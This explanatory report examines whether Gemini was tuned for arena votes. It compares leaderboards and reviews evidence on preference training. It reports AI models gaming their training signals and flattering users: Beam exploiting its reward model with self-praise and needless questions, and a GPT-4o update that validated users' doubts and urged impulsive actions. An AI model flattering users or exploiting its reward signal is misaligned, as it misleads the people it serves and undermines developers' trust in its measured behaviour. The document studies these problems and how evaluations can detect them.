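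The researchers describe the result as a sign of possible overfitting, in which a model does well on familiar material and worse on new material. The MMLU scores are weak evidence of this. They fell by 2.1 points with 30% arena data but by 0.6 with 70%, and the researchers call them very similar in the study's appendix. Examples of chatbot answers probably would not teach a model much academic knowledge, so a model could become more useful in conversation while its MMLU score stayed flat.

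The result is also hard to apply to Gemini. The researchers think they underestimated the effect, because large companies may have five to ten times as much arena data and would tune their training more carefully. But a large company probably starts with better conversational data than the 0% model had, so arena data would add less.

### What Google has disclosed

*Gemma 2* (2024), Google DeepMind's report on its second generation of open models, says the training data included the prompts, "but not the answers", from LMSYS-Chat-1M. This is a public dataset of a million conversations that LMSYS collected on its website and released in 2023. A larger model wrote most of the answers that Gemma 2 learned from. Google then used the same collection of prompts for reinforcement learning, with a reward model trained on English-language preference data whose source it did not name.

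Google trained Gemma 2 on prompts from arena visitors, using data that any competitor could download. The 27-billion-parameter version then scored 1218 on the arena, 12 points above Meta's Llama 3 70B, a model more than twice its size. Before post-training, Gemma had trailed Llama on four of the five standard tests Google used to compare them. This pattern would be expected if the arena prompts helped, but other parts of Gemma's post-training could equally explain it. Google's published experiments on Gemma 2 cover its architecture, formatting and use of a larger teacher model, but do not isolate the effect of the prompts.

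The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) does not mention LMSYS prompts in its account of post-training. It lists reward models "trained with human feedback data", again without a source, along with rewards for code that runs and for correct mathematical answers. The largest Gemma 3 scored 1338 on the arena in preliminary results, 118 points above its predecessor and 36 above Gemini 1.5 Pro. It also beat Gemini 1.5 Pro in mathematics, but it correctly answered only 42.4% of the science questions in GPQA Diamond, against 59.1% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 10.0% of the factual questions in SimpleQA, against 24.9%. Arena voters can evidently prefer a model that does considerably worse on tests of knowledge, whether or not its developer used arena data.

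None of this shows how Google trained Gemini. The original *Gemma* (2024) report says that the open models' architectures, data and training recipes were "inspired by" Gemini, which is a much weaker claim than that the two families share training data. That influence also runs from Gemini to Gemma, so a dataset that Google added for Gemma 2 need not have been used to train Gemini.

Google's first report on its main models, *Gemini* (2023), says the company trained its reward model on human raters' comparisons of possible answers. The raters also gave feedback on individual answers, which the arena's voting does not provide, so that part of the data must have come from elsewhere. The Gemini 2.5 report also mentions human preferences but does not say who supplied them. Neither report is evidence that Google combined its own raters' judgments with arena conversations, though it could have done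 so.

### How Beam learned from an in-house arena

The AI company Reflection gives a much more detailed account of training for this kind of preference in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The report describes an "in-house arena" that guided the post-training of Beam, a large model with public weights. An AI judge compared Beam's answers to 455 open-ended prompts with those of six other models, and Reflection converted the results into scores with the Bradley-Terry model.

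Reflection adjusted the judge's instructions to match human ratings. Every two weeks, annotators compared new answers to 200 to 300 prompts and rated them on nine qualities, including correctness, coverage, focus and tone. Five people judged each pair, and Reflection averaged the ratings of the three who agreed most. Coverage mattered most to annotators when Beam was weak, but as the model improved, they cared more about whether an answer stayed on point.

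During training, a separate reward model rated each of Beam's answers on a five-level scale by comparing it with a fixed reference answer. This reward model favoured long answers, so Reflection subtracted a penalty proportional to length. Reflection also penalized other ways Beam gained reward without giving a better answer, such as asking unnecessary follow-up questions and praising its own work.

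In the first version of this training, Beam's score on the in-house arena peaked early and then collapsed because the model had learned to exploit the reward model. Reflection switched to stronger judges and better reference answers, but the score levelled off early. After Reflection also fixed the faults that Beam was exploiting, the score rose throughout training, to about 1044 on a scale where GLM-5.2, a competing open model, scored 1000. The in-house arena predicted that Beam would win 56.5% of comparisons with GLM-5.2, and human raters preferred Beam in 56.3%.

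Reflection also worked out how a habit spreads during this kind of training. If π is the share of answers that show the habit and L is the logarithm of its odds, then

dL/dt ≈ 2κη · g · π(1 − π)

Here g measures how much more reward answers with the habit get, in standard deviations, and κη is a constant that Reflection estimated from one training run. A habit spreads if g is positive, dies out if g is negative, and stays about as common as it was if g is zero. Rare habits change slowly at first. At the same g, the log-odds of a habit found in 2% of answers move about 13 times more slowly than those of a habit found in half of them. Reflection used such forecasts to find and suppress unnecessary formatting and answers that followed a rigid template. By the same equation, flattery would spread if the reward model scored it slightly higher, even if nobody at the company had asked for it.

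Beam shows that a company can train towards arena-style preferences without conversations from the public arena, so tighter limits on access to arena data would not prevent this. Reflection's instructions to its annotators, however, listed a sycophantic tone as a fault, and arena voters get no such instruction. Beam is not evidence about Gemini's training. Google also used a language model to assess answers when it trained Gemini 2.5, but did not describe what that model preferred or whether Gemini learned to exploit it.

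## Llama 4 and GPT-4o as comparison cases

In April 2025, two of Google's competitors acknowledged that they had tuned a chatbot towards what people like. Meta entered one tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick in LMArena and released a different one. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, then withdrew the update within days because it flattered users. The evidence of tuning for approval is more direct in both cases than it is for Gemini.

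### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Maverick, a model that anyone could download and run on a single server, on 5 April. *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) advertised an arena score of 1417, which Meta attributed to "an experimental chat version". Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reported that this version ranked second, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its score was about 20 points below Gemini's March score, a gap at which it would win about 47% of decisive votes between the two.

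People who tried the downloadable model soon noticed that it behaved differently. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*, the difference remained even with Meta's recommended standing instructions. The votes were real, but Meta had not released the model that received them. Interconnects' *Llama 4*, which found this explanation in Meta's own announcement, called the results "fake" for that reason.

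Meta had partly disclosed the tuning. The arena listed the model as "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", and Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reported Meta's explanation that it had tuned this version for "conversationality". Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted that the arena did not specifically forbid customized models. But Meta did not tell readers that the score was for a different version from the one they could download.

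The arena's operators responded on 8 April with a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. They said Meta should have made clearer that it had customized the model "to optimize for human preference", and that Meta's reading of their policy "did not match what we expect". They published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, promised to add the released version and said they were updating their policies. By 11 April the released version ranked 32nd.

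Later that month, Arena said in its reply to *The Leaderboard Illusion* that it had always published results only for publicly available models. The experimental Maverick is hard to reconcile with that claim. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, called the April statement a "pseudo-apology" and asked Arena to disclose how many variants a company had tested and how they had scored.

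In *Mark Zuckerberg — AI will write most Meta code in 18 months*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, that the released Maverick ranked 35th. Zuckerberg replied that it had been "relatively easy" for his team to tune a version that could rank near the top, and that the released version was not tuned this way. He also said that optimizing too much for tests like the arena had "led us astray", because it had not produced the best product or the most use of Meta's assistant.

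Zuckerberg was defending a poorly ranked model, so he had a reason to play down the arena, and he gave no figures for the effect on Meta's product. Still, his remarks are unusually direct evidence that a large company could tune a model for arena votes and considered the result worse for its own users. They do not show that Google did the same, though it had the means to.

### What the tuning changed

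The published battles let outsiders measure how the two versions differed. In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) gave the released Maverick the same prompts and had an AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compare its answers with those of the arena version. Each trait's score, from −1 to 1, is the share of pairs in which the arena version showed more of the trait minus the share in which the released version did. A score of 0.97 for length means that the judge found the arena version's answer longer in at least 97% of pairs.

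The researchers also compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with GPT-4o on 500 arena prompts, which gives a sense of scale.

| Trait | Arena Maverick compared with released Maverick | Gemini 2.5 Pro compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| More bold and italics | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| More enthusiastic | 0.95 | 0.36 |
| Engages more with the user | 0.95 | 0.25 |
| More personal pronouns | 0.94 | 0.39 |
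| More formal | −0.37 | 0.17 |
| More concise | −0.75 | −0.45 |

The two versions of Maverick differed in nearly every answer. Gemini's answers were longer and more heavily formatted than GPT-4o's, but Google and OpenAI built those models separately, so the differences could have many causes. Comparing two versions of the same model is a much better test of what tuning does, although Meta did not say whether the versions differed in anything besides tuning.

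The judge is more reliable for some traits than for others. Its choices matched two of the researchers' labels about 95% of the time on which answer was more verbose and 89% on which had more structured formatting. The researchers did not check enthusiasm this way. When they repeated the Gemini comparison with a Claude model as judge, the scores for length and bold text barely changed, but the score for engaging with the user rose from 0.25 to 0.55.

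Users mostly noticed the emojis. Digital Watch reported that the released version lacked the "emoji-filled" style of the arena answers. Emojis probably won few votes, since LMArena found in its analysis of tone that they had almost no effect.

This evidence does not establish that the arena version was sycophantic. Agreement with users was not among the five largest differences in its favour, and a model can be chatty and enthusiastic and still correct mistakes. However, this score is low for any trait that matters in only a few conversations, so agreement could have increased without ranking in the top five.

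### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

Zuckerberg said Meta would rely instead on what users of its own products reported and preferred. OpenAI had relied on similar evidence for its GPT-4o update, which it finished rolling out on 25 April. By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

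OpenAI blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback" in its first statement that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. In a longer account published on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company wrote that the model had flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains GPT-4o with several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

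A simplified calculation shows how changes that are harmless separately can cause a problem together. Suppose an agreeable answer scores 1 point lower than a frank one on the main reward but 3 points higher on user ratings. If user ratings make up a share w of the total reward, the agreeable answer's advantage is

3w − (1 − w) = 4w − 1

The advantage is −0.4 when w is 0.15, so training favours the frank answer, but it rises to +0.2 when w is 0.30, and training then favours the agreeable one. Two changes that each add 0.15 to the weight of user approval would therefore pass separate tests but together produce a sycophantic model. These numbers are illustrative, because OpenAI did not publish its weights.

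OpenAI's pre-launch tests did not catch the problem. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, and the small number of ChatGPT users who tried the new model seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Like the new reward, these measure approval, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well on them.

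Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were mostly concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk for some time. None of the tests that OpenAI required before a launch tracked it. OpenAI chose the favourable user data over the testers' vague warning, and later called this "the wrong call". It has since promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user trials look good.

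This account is credible because OpenAI was admitting a mistake, but it does not prove the cause. OpenAI described its explanation as an "early assessment" and wrote that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It did not publish an experiment that removed only the new reward, or a measurement of how much more sycophantic the model had become.

### ChatGPT ratings and arena votes

The feedback OpenAI described came from ChatGPT users, not arena voters, and OpenAI did not mention the arena in either statement. ChatGPT users who give a thumbs-up are rating a single answer, and they often use the assistant every day and may want personal advice. Arena voters compare two anonymous answers, usually after one exchange. The GPT-4o case therefore shows that training on approval can contribute to sycophancy, but not that arena votes would have the same effect.

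Findeis and colleagues' data on voters gives some reason to expect a similar effect. They labelled 10,000 English-language arena conversations from June to August 2024, the summer Google first took first place. When one answer agreed with the user more than the other, voters chose it about 65% of the time. When one answer was more inclined to agree with the user even if the user was factually wrong, voters chose it about 64% of the time. Expert and non-expert annotators in the MultiPref dataset chose such answers only 32% of the time.

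These figures are the most direct evidence so far that arena votes reward agreement, including agreement with mistakes. However, the labels are uncertain because the judge matched people's choice of the more factually correct answer only 64% of the time, and the researchers did not check its agreement labels. Some of the apparent agreement may also be willingness to follow requests that the other model refused, since arena voters dislike refusals.

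The judge saw a difference in agreement in only 11% of conversations, and in agreement despite a factual error in 5%, whereas the answers differed in length in 96%. A company that tuned a model for arena votes would therefore gain more from longer answers than from flattery. But it could also make the model more flattering without intending to, as OpenAI did.

### How the evidence on Gemini compares

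| Question | Llama 4 Maverick | GPT-4o update | Gemini's first-place versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the ranked model the one released? | No | Does not apply, since OpenAI's account concerns ChatGPT | Yes, though Google later redirected some version names |
| Did the maker describe the training signal? | The aim, but not the data | Yes, thumbs ratings from ChatGPT users | In part: human preferences from an unnamed source |
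| Did anyone measure the change in behaviour? | Yes, outsiders compared the two versions | OpenAI confirmed a change but published no scores | Google published no measurement of flattery in its account of post-training |

Google compares well with Meta on the first question. It gave developers access to the experimental checkpoints that took first place, and the June version of Gemini 2.5 Pro became the stable model. Users could therefore test what arena voters had ranked. However, access did not always last, as with the redirected March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

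People discovered the Maverick discrepancy because they could run the released model themselves and compare its answers with those in the arena. Gemini runs only on Google's servers, which also supply its answers to the arena, so outsiders have to trust that the arena and the public get the same model. The need for that trust is not a reason to suspect that Google did what Meta did.

Google has been less specific than OpenAI about the training signal. It did not say whose preferences it used to train Gemini 2.5, so they could have come from arena voters, users of the Gemini app or neither. Meta's announcement is no clearer about the experimental Maverick. It describes Maverick's training in general, including a last stage for "corner cases related to model response quality", but does not mention arena data. Meta did say what it tuned the arena version for, whereas Google said only that it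 had improved the June version's "style and structure" in response to feedback.

The main thing missing from the Gemini record is a comparison of models before and after such a change. Some developers remembered the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro as more willing to disagree than the May version, but they did not test both on the same prompts. Findeis and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro complimented users' questions far more often than GPT-4o did, but they included no earlier Gemini model, so their result does not show whether the behavior was new.

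A better test would give the March, May and June versions the same prompts, some containing mistakes, and count how often each version agreed. Outsiders can no longer reach the May version by its name, which now leads to the stable model. They could still compare saved answers, as Findeis and colleagues did with Maverick, if the arena published all three versions' battles.

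## Gemini 3 and Gemini 4: arena rank compared with other tests

Gemini 3 Pro took first place on the arena in November 2025, and a year later Gemini 4 models held the top three places. By then, other organisations had ranked many of the same models, and the arena had added rankings for longer work. Models that placed first in the arena's main text ranking have usually ranked high elsewhere, but often not first.

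### Why Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell

Gemini 3 Pro entered the text ranking on 18 November 2025 with a score of 1501, against 1451 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A 50-point lead means winning about 57.1% of decisive votes. But in June Google had reported a score of 1470 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The lead over that older score would be only 31 points, which means winning about 54.4% of decisive votes.

LMArena's changelog has no entry on Gemini 2.5 Pro's score, so the cause of the 19-point fall can only be inferred. It lists several changes in method between the two dates. In July 2025 the arena tightened its vote filters and began giving less weight to pairs of models that meet often. In September it started removing votes from users whose choices looked arbitrary. The switch to style control as the default may also have contributed, if it came after Google's announcement.

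Reweighting can change a model's score without any new votes, because real votes don't follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly and different pairings can imply different scores for the same model. For example, if 9,000 votes against a strong rival imply a score of 1475 and 1,000 votes against a weaker one imply 1435, counting every vote equally gives about 1471, while weighting the two pairings equally gives 1455.

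Later votes could also have reduced the effect of luck on the June score. Based on the changelog, a change of method is a likely explanation, but it is not possible to say how many of the 19 points came from each change.

Gemini 3 Pro's score then drifted down too. BestHub's *2026 AI Model Leaderboards* (2026) put it at 1489 after more than 25,000 votes. The figure is plausible, but the source is weak because it states that Google held the top three places while listing a Grok model second. By November 2026 the model ranked 24th, among models scoring about 1485.

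The votes had changed in the meantime. Since March 2026 the arena has turned 10% of the chats in which visitors pick a model by name into blind battles partway through, and in May it began counting the votes from these battles. They include the earlier conversation, and their requests are longer, harder and more often about coding. LMArena found that voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left, and that a model had an advantage if a model from the same company had written the earlier turns. It now corrects for both effects.

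Scores from different years are therefore poor evidence of progress. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 1527, which is 26 points above Gemini 3 Pro's entry score but about 42 above Gemini 3 Pro's probable score on the same day. The same-day gap is the right comparison, and it means Carbon should win about 56% of decisive votes between the two.

### Three Gemini 4 models at the top

The bank MUFG publishes copies of the arena ranking for its clients. *The Evolution of Global AI LM Rankings* (MUFG, 2026) lists Gemini 2.5 Pro first in July 2025 and no Gemini model in the top five in July 2026, when Anthropic held the first four places. On 8 April 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro was third and Gemini 3 Pro fifth, according to *Global AI LM Rankings in April 2026* (MUFG, 2026).

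Google returned to first place at the end of September with Gemini 4 Argon. The Chinese news report *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三* (杨, 2026) gives Argon's first score as 1525, against 1509 for Claude Opus 5.5, which had led for only a few days. Carbon and Neon followed. Arena's text table of 22 November 2026 does not show confidence intervals, but *AI 大模型周榜* (IT之家, 2026), a weekly digest of the arena's rankings, gives them for the previous week.

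| Model | Score and 95% interval, 9–15 November | Votes | Score, 22 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1526 ±10 | 4,273 | 1527 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1522 ±5 | 20,779 | 1520 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Not yet listed | – | 1512 |
| Muse Wonder (Meta) | 1511 ±6 | 12,696 | 1512 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1507 ±6 | 15,793 | 1507 |

杨 gives Carbon 1528 for the same 22 November update, a negligible difference. It is uncertain whether Carbon ranks above Argon, because the 4 points between them in mid-November are well within the error. The interval for Meta's Muse Wonder reaches 1517, overlapping Carbon's, which begins at 1516, so the two would have shared first place under the ranking rule the arena used until late 2025. Carbon's 19-point lead over Claude Opus 5.5 is unlikely to be due to chance, but it corresponds to winning only 52.7% of decisive votes.

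Neon's third place is the least secure. Arena's table of 18 November listed Neon at 1518 with reasoning effort set to "high". Four days later, Neon was at 1512 under the label "xHigh", tied with Muse Wonder.

### Web pages and longer jobs

Carbon ranked fourth on the arena's web development ranking in mid-November, with a score of 1768 ±15. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 1838 ±21, and at that gap Carbon would lose about 60% of decisive votes between the two. The models on either side of Carbon, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, were within 4 points of it, so it could rank anywhere from third to fifth.

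Scores are also much more spread out in the web development ranking than in the text ranking. In IT之家's tables, the first and tenth text models are 29 points apart, so the leader would win about 54% of decisive votes against the tenth. In web development the gap is 134 points, and the leader would win about 68%.

The arena's agent ranking does not use pairwise votes at all. An agent is a model that carries out a job in many steps, running programs and editing files along the way. When a visitor starts such a session, the site assigns a model at random. Arena then records what happens, including whether the user marks the task as a success, whether praise outnumbers complaints, whether the model acts on corrections, how it recovers from failed commands and whether it tries to use tools that don't exist. For each signal, the effect of a model is

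effect = average outcome with this model − average outcome across all models

Random assignment prevents a model from doing better simply by attracting easier jobs. Arena originally averaged the effects into a "net improvement" and replaced this with an index on 18 November 2026. The ranking still partly reflects users' approval, since praise counts towards it, but a user who has watched a program fail has more evidence than one who has read a single answer.

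Gemini 3.1 Pro did poorly in the first agent ranking, which Arena published in June 2026. It was ninth with a net improvement of 1.4%, against 10.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on its high setting. GLM-5.1, an open Chinese model, was just ahead of it with 3.4%. In April's text ranking, Gemini 3.1 Pro had been third and GLM-5.1 fourteenth.

The Gemini 4 models did much better. In mid-November Carbon was third (16.9% ±0.7), behind Claude Fable 5.2 (30.5% ±3.1) and Claude Opus 5.5 (19.5% ±2.0). 杨 reports that Fable 5.2 was still first on the new index, with Neon second, Carbon fourth and Argon eleventh. Argon was the weakest of the three at longer work, although it had been second in the text ranking with five times as many votes as Carbon.

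Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), which covers only coding tasks, ranked Neon fourth and Carbon seventh on 22 November. Fable 5.2 was first, 107 points ahead of the next model. It took a median of an hour per task and cost $33, compared with 17 minutes and about $2 for Carbon. Some of Fable's lead may come from doing more work on each task, which it has little chance to do in a short chat.

### Rankings from other organisations

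Scale AI also ranks models by people's preferences. In a copy of its ranking from 4 March 2026, Gemini 3 Flash, Google's smaller model, tied for first with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chat model, and Gemini 3 Pro tied for third with Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the arena, Gemini 3 Pro had entered 50 points above Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in early 2026 it was still 18 points above Flash. The tie on Scale's ranking doesn't prove that the two Pro models are equally good, but Scale's voters evidently did not see Gemini 3 Pro as a clear improvement over Gemini 2.5 Pro. The copy predates Gemini 4.

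AutoBench has language models judge each other's answers. Its fourth run used 21 models as judges and ranked Gemini 3 Pro third of 33, behind two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5, although AutoBench noted that Gemini led almost every outside academic test. AI judges can share people's taste for particular styles, so their rankings are not an independent measure of correctness.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, bases its Intelligence Index on nine evaluations that use set tasks rather than visitors' votes for chat answers. In October, its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported that Carbon scored 59 points and ranked first in four of the nine, including tests of scientific work and factual knowledge. Carbon did not lead in coding or office-style knowledge work. On a separate index for coding agents, it scored 59 with Google's coding tool, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored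 62 with Anthropic's.

Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) put the overall lead at only one point over Claude Opus 5.5 and two over GPT-6 Astra. The index was also a day old. *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě*, an article in the Czech newspaper Hospodářské noviny, noted that Artificial Analysis had just made its most radical change of method, and that the scores of open Chinese models then fell by tens of per cent. Most of the new index uses private questions, which makes leaked answers less of a concern, but a one-point lead could easily disappear with a different choice of tests.

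Playtech's *Google dă lovitura cu Gemini 4 Carbon* reports that Carbon came second on GDPx, a set of 206 difficult professional tasks from the research firm SemiAnalysis. It scored 10.9%, behind Claude Opus 5.5 with 12%. When SemiAnalysis left out the tasks on cybersecurity, biology and AI alignment, GPT-6 Astra moved into first place, and two more models passed Carbon. Some of Carbon's rivals refuse requests in those fields for safety reasons, so its rank on the full test partly reflects that it answered requests they refused.

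### Gemini 3.1 Pro in use

Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February 2026, did better on fixed tests than in the arena. Mowshowitz wrote in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that it led the Artificial Analysis index by three points, and *Gemini Takes the Lead*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, also reported that it ranked first there. Mowshowitz listed other wins, including LiveBench, a general test on which it beat Claude Opus 4.6 by 3.6 points, and APEX-Agents, which tests agents on professional work.

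He was less enthusiastic about the model itself. He wrote that most people he knew of had tried it briefly and had the same reaction: "It's a Gemini model." One developer he quoted found it very smart and better with tools than earlier Geminis, but said its "weird taste in coding" might make it uncompetitive. Another user liked its personality and considered switching to it from Claude.

These are a few people's impressions, and Mowshowitz's readers are heavy users of Claude and other coding tools. Still, the impressions fit June's agent ranking better than they fit the set tests. The arena's text ranking fell between the agent ranking and the set tests, with Gemini 3.1 Pro third in April behind two versions of Claude Opus 4.6.

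### The results side by side

| Ranking | Date | What it measures | Place of Gemini models | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, text | November 2025 | Votes on chat answers | 3 Pro 1st | Gemini 3 Pro |
| AutoBench | After Gemini 3 Pro's release | AI judges' ratings of answers | 3 Pro 3rd | GPT-5.1 |
| Artificial Analysis index | February 2026 | Set tasks | 3.1 Pro 1st | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
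| Scale AI | March 2026 | People's preferences between answers | 3 Flash joint 1st, 3 Pro and 2.5 Pro joint 3rd | GPT-5.2 chat and Gemini 3 Flash |
| Arena, text | 8 April 2026 | Votes on chat answers | 3.1 Pro 3rd | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Arena, agents | June 2026 | Outcomes of users' multi-step jobs | 3.1 Pro 9th | GPT-5.5 |
| Artificial Analysis index, version 5 | 28 October 2026 | Set tasks, mostly private | Carbon 1st | Gemini 4 Carbon |
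| GDPx | Autumn 2026 | Difficult professional tasks | Carbon 2nd | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Arena, web development | 9–15 November 2026 | Votes on working web pages | Carbon 4th | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Arena, text | 22 November 2026 | Votes on chat answers | Carbon 1st, Argon 2nd, Neon 3rd | Gemini 4 Carbon |
| Arena, coding agents | 22 November 2026 | Outcomes of users' coding jobs | Neon 4th, Carbon 7th | Claude Fable 5.2 |
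| Arena, all agents | Late November 2026 | Outcomes of users' multi-step jobs | Neon 2nd, Carbon 4th, Argon 11th | Claude Fable 5.2 |

The simplest explanation for Carbon's results is that it is a very capable model. It came first on the text arena and on an index of set tasks, second on GDPx, and fourth or better on two of the arena's harder rankings. Pleasant formatting would not produce these results. The same argument held for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it is stronger here because more of the tests are private or involve real work.

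Capability does not explain the order at the top of the text ranking. Carbon scored 9 points higher than Argon on the Artificial Analysis index, a much larger gap than the one between Carbon and GPT-6 Astra, yet voters rated Carbon and Argon almost equally. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth in web development but was not among the top 15 text models. In the text ranking, Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, scored within 4 points of Claude Opus 5.5, from September, and some 20 points above Claude Opus 4.8, which came out between them.

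As with Gemini 2.5 Pro and its predecessor, many chat requests are probably too easy to separate the models, so a model that suits voters' taste can rank above a more capable one. If so, Google's particular strength is in short conversations, and its first three places are weak evidence of how well its models handle harder work. Argon fits this explanation well because it ranked second in text but eleventh among agents. Neon did better among agents than in chat, which doesn't fit.

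The people and the tasks also differ between rankings. Scale and the arena both ask people which answer they prefer, so their disagreement about Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro must come from who voted, what they asked or how each company calculates its ranks. Effort settings also differ. Claude Opus 5.5 ran on "high" in the text ranking, but on "max" in the Artificial Analysis tests and the web development ranking. The higher setting raised its score on the Coding Index by 65 points. Google's lead over Anthropic in text is therefore over a model running below its maximum effort setting.

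These explanations are compatible, and the evidence does not show precisely how much each contributes. First place in the arena is a reasonable sign that a model is among the best half-dozen for chat, but a poor guide to which of those will do best at a long coding job.

### Private tests and launch scores since Gemini 3

Google has very probably continued to test models on the arena before release. LMArena's changelog shows that Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Argon each joined the text ranking on the day Google announced them, although a model needs at least 1,000 votes to qualify. The arena received roughly 12,600 votes a day between 18 and 22 November 2026, so a new model could in principle collect 1,000 within a day by appearing in 8% of battles. But Google quoted Gemini 3 Pro's arena score of 1501 in its launch announcement, so visitors must have voted on the model before then.

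Arena also marks Neon and another new model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, as "Preliminary" on its Coding Index. If the tag means the same thing as in the chat rankings, Google tested both privately. The number of other variants it tried is not public.

It is less clear whether Carbon's 4,273 votes came from a private test. Google launched Carbon on 28 October. 杨 says it took first place the next day, but IT之家 describes a debut in the second week of November. If the later date is right, Google could have collected the votes after launch.

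Arena's stated rule was to publish results only for publicly available models. It ranked Argon on 30 September, but Artificial Analysis noted that Google had at first released the model only to selected users, as it later did with Carbon. Arena either now counts a restricted release as public or made an exception for Argon, which most of its visitors could not use anywhere else.

Google seems to have given arena scores less prominence in its publicity during 2026. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, its chief executive led with a result on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles. For Carbon, Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon promises 'significant leap' in AI coding and cybersecurity* describes launch benchmarks with the Artificial Analysis index as the general measure. This need not be a change of policy, since Gemini 3.1 Pro was not first on the arena in April and Carbon may not have had an arena score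 when Google announced it.

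## Tests of whether Gemini flatters its users

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models in *From Preference Data to Personalization* and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model behind Google's first places in 2025, endorsed users' mistaken or doubtful claims most often. Gemini 3 scored higher on the arena than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but most tests suggest that it flatters users less, so the earlier model's flattery may not have come from Google's pursuit of votes.

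Gemini may have come to flatter users more because Arena voters prefer agreeable answers and Google's training, or its choice between variants, favors what voters prefer. To test what voters prefer, researchers need real votes, labeled to show which answer agreed with the user and whether the user was right. To test the effect of Google's training or choice of variants, they need a model from before and after it learned from preferences, or the arena scores of the variants Google rejected. To test whether flattery increased, they need to give the same prompts to successive versions of Gemini.

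### Agreement in preference data

The best-known early evidence comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They found sycophantic answers from several AI assistants, all trained on human feedback. To see whether the feedback was responsible, they analysed a public Anthropic dataset in which people had chosen the more helpful of two answers. They described each pair with 23 features and estimated how each feature affected the choice. Other things being equal, people somewhat preferred the answer that matched the user's beliefs. But people also preferred truthful answers, so these preferences conflict when the user is wrong.

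Anthropic's raters were crowdworkers who imagined that they had written the requests. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, working at Meta, also looked at arena votes. They selected 12,759 conversations in which the user had made at least one claim, then used Gemini 3 Flash to grade both answers on a seven-step scale from a strong challenge to explicit validation. The two answers got the same grade in about half of the votes. In the rest, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the time. Findeis and colleagues had put this figure at about 65%, using a different judge.

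The researchers also marked unwarranted agreement with the user's claim and unwarranted corrections of it. The win rates below are calculated from the shares they published.

| How one answer differed from the other | Share of votes | How often that answer won |
|---|---|---|
| More agreeable | 48.2% | 59% |
| Agreed when it should not have | 19.7% | 55% |
| Challenged the user when it should not have | 8.5% | 26% |

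Voters punished needless corrections much more than they rewarded undeserved agreement, so part of their apparent preference for agreement is a reasonable dislike of chatbots that dispute correct statements. The 55% for undeserved agreement is well below the 64% that Findeis and colleagues found for agreement with factual errors, though the two teams defined the behaviour differently.

Arena voters' preference for agreeable answers was much stronger on some subjects. When users made moral or interpersonal claims that the grader judged invalid, voters chose the more agreeable answer 23.4 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. The margin was 3.4 points in Anthropic's data and −2.3 points in Community Alignment, a dataset for which people in five countries chose between four answers. When arena users made invalid claims but seemed open to correction, voters favored the less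 agreeable answer by 3.5 points. Arena users may be most likely to reward flattery when they want someone to take their side.

These subject margins are less certain than the overall result. The researchers published only margins from more than 100 comparisons, and at that size chance could shift a margin by about 13 points either way. The 23.4-point margin would still be positive, but the −3.5-point margin could easily be zero. The counts also don't adjust for length or for which models wrote the answers, and an agreeable answer may win because it is longer. The grader is fairly reliable, since it matched the majority of human labels on 92% of 299 test examples.

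These figures give a rough estimate of how much flattery could raise a model's arena score. Suppose a quarter of conversations contain a claim, and undeserved agreement raises the chance of winning from 50% to 55%. A model that wrongly agreed in all of those conversations, against opponents that never did, would increase its overall share of votes won by about 1.3 percentage points, or 9 arena points. If it wrongly agreed in an extra tenth of them, it would gain less than one point. By comparison, a typical length advantage added about 43 points in 2024.

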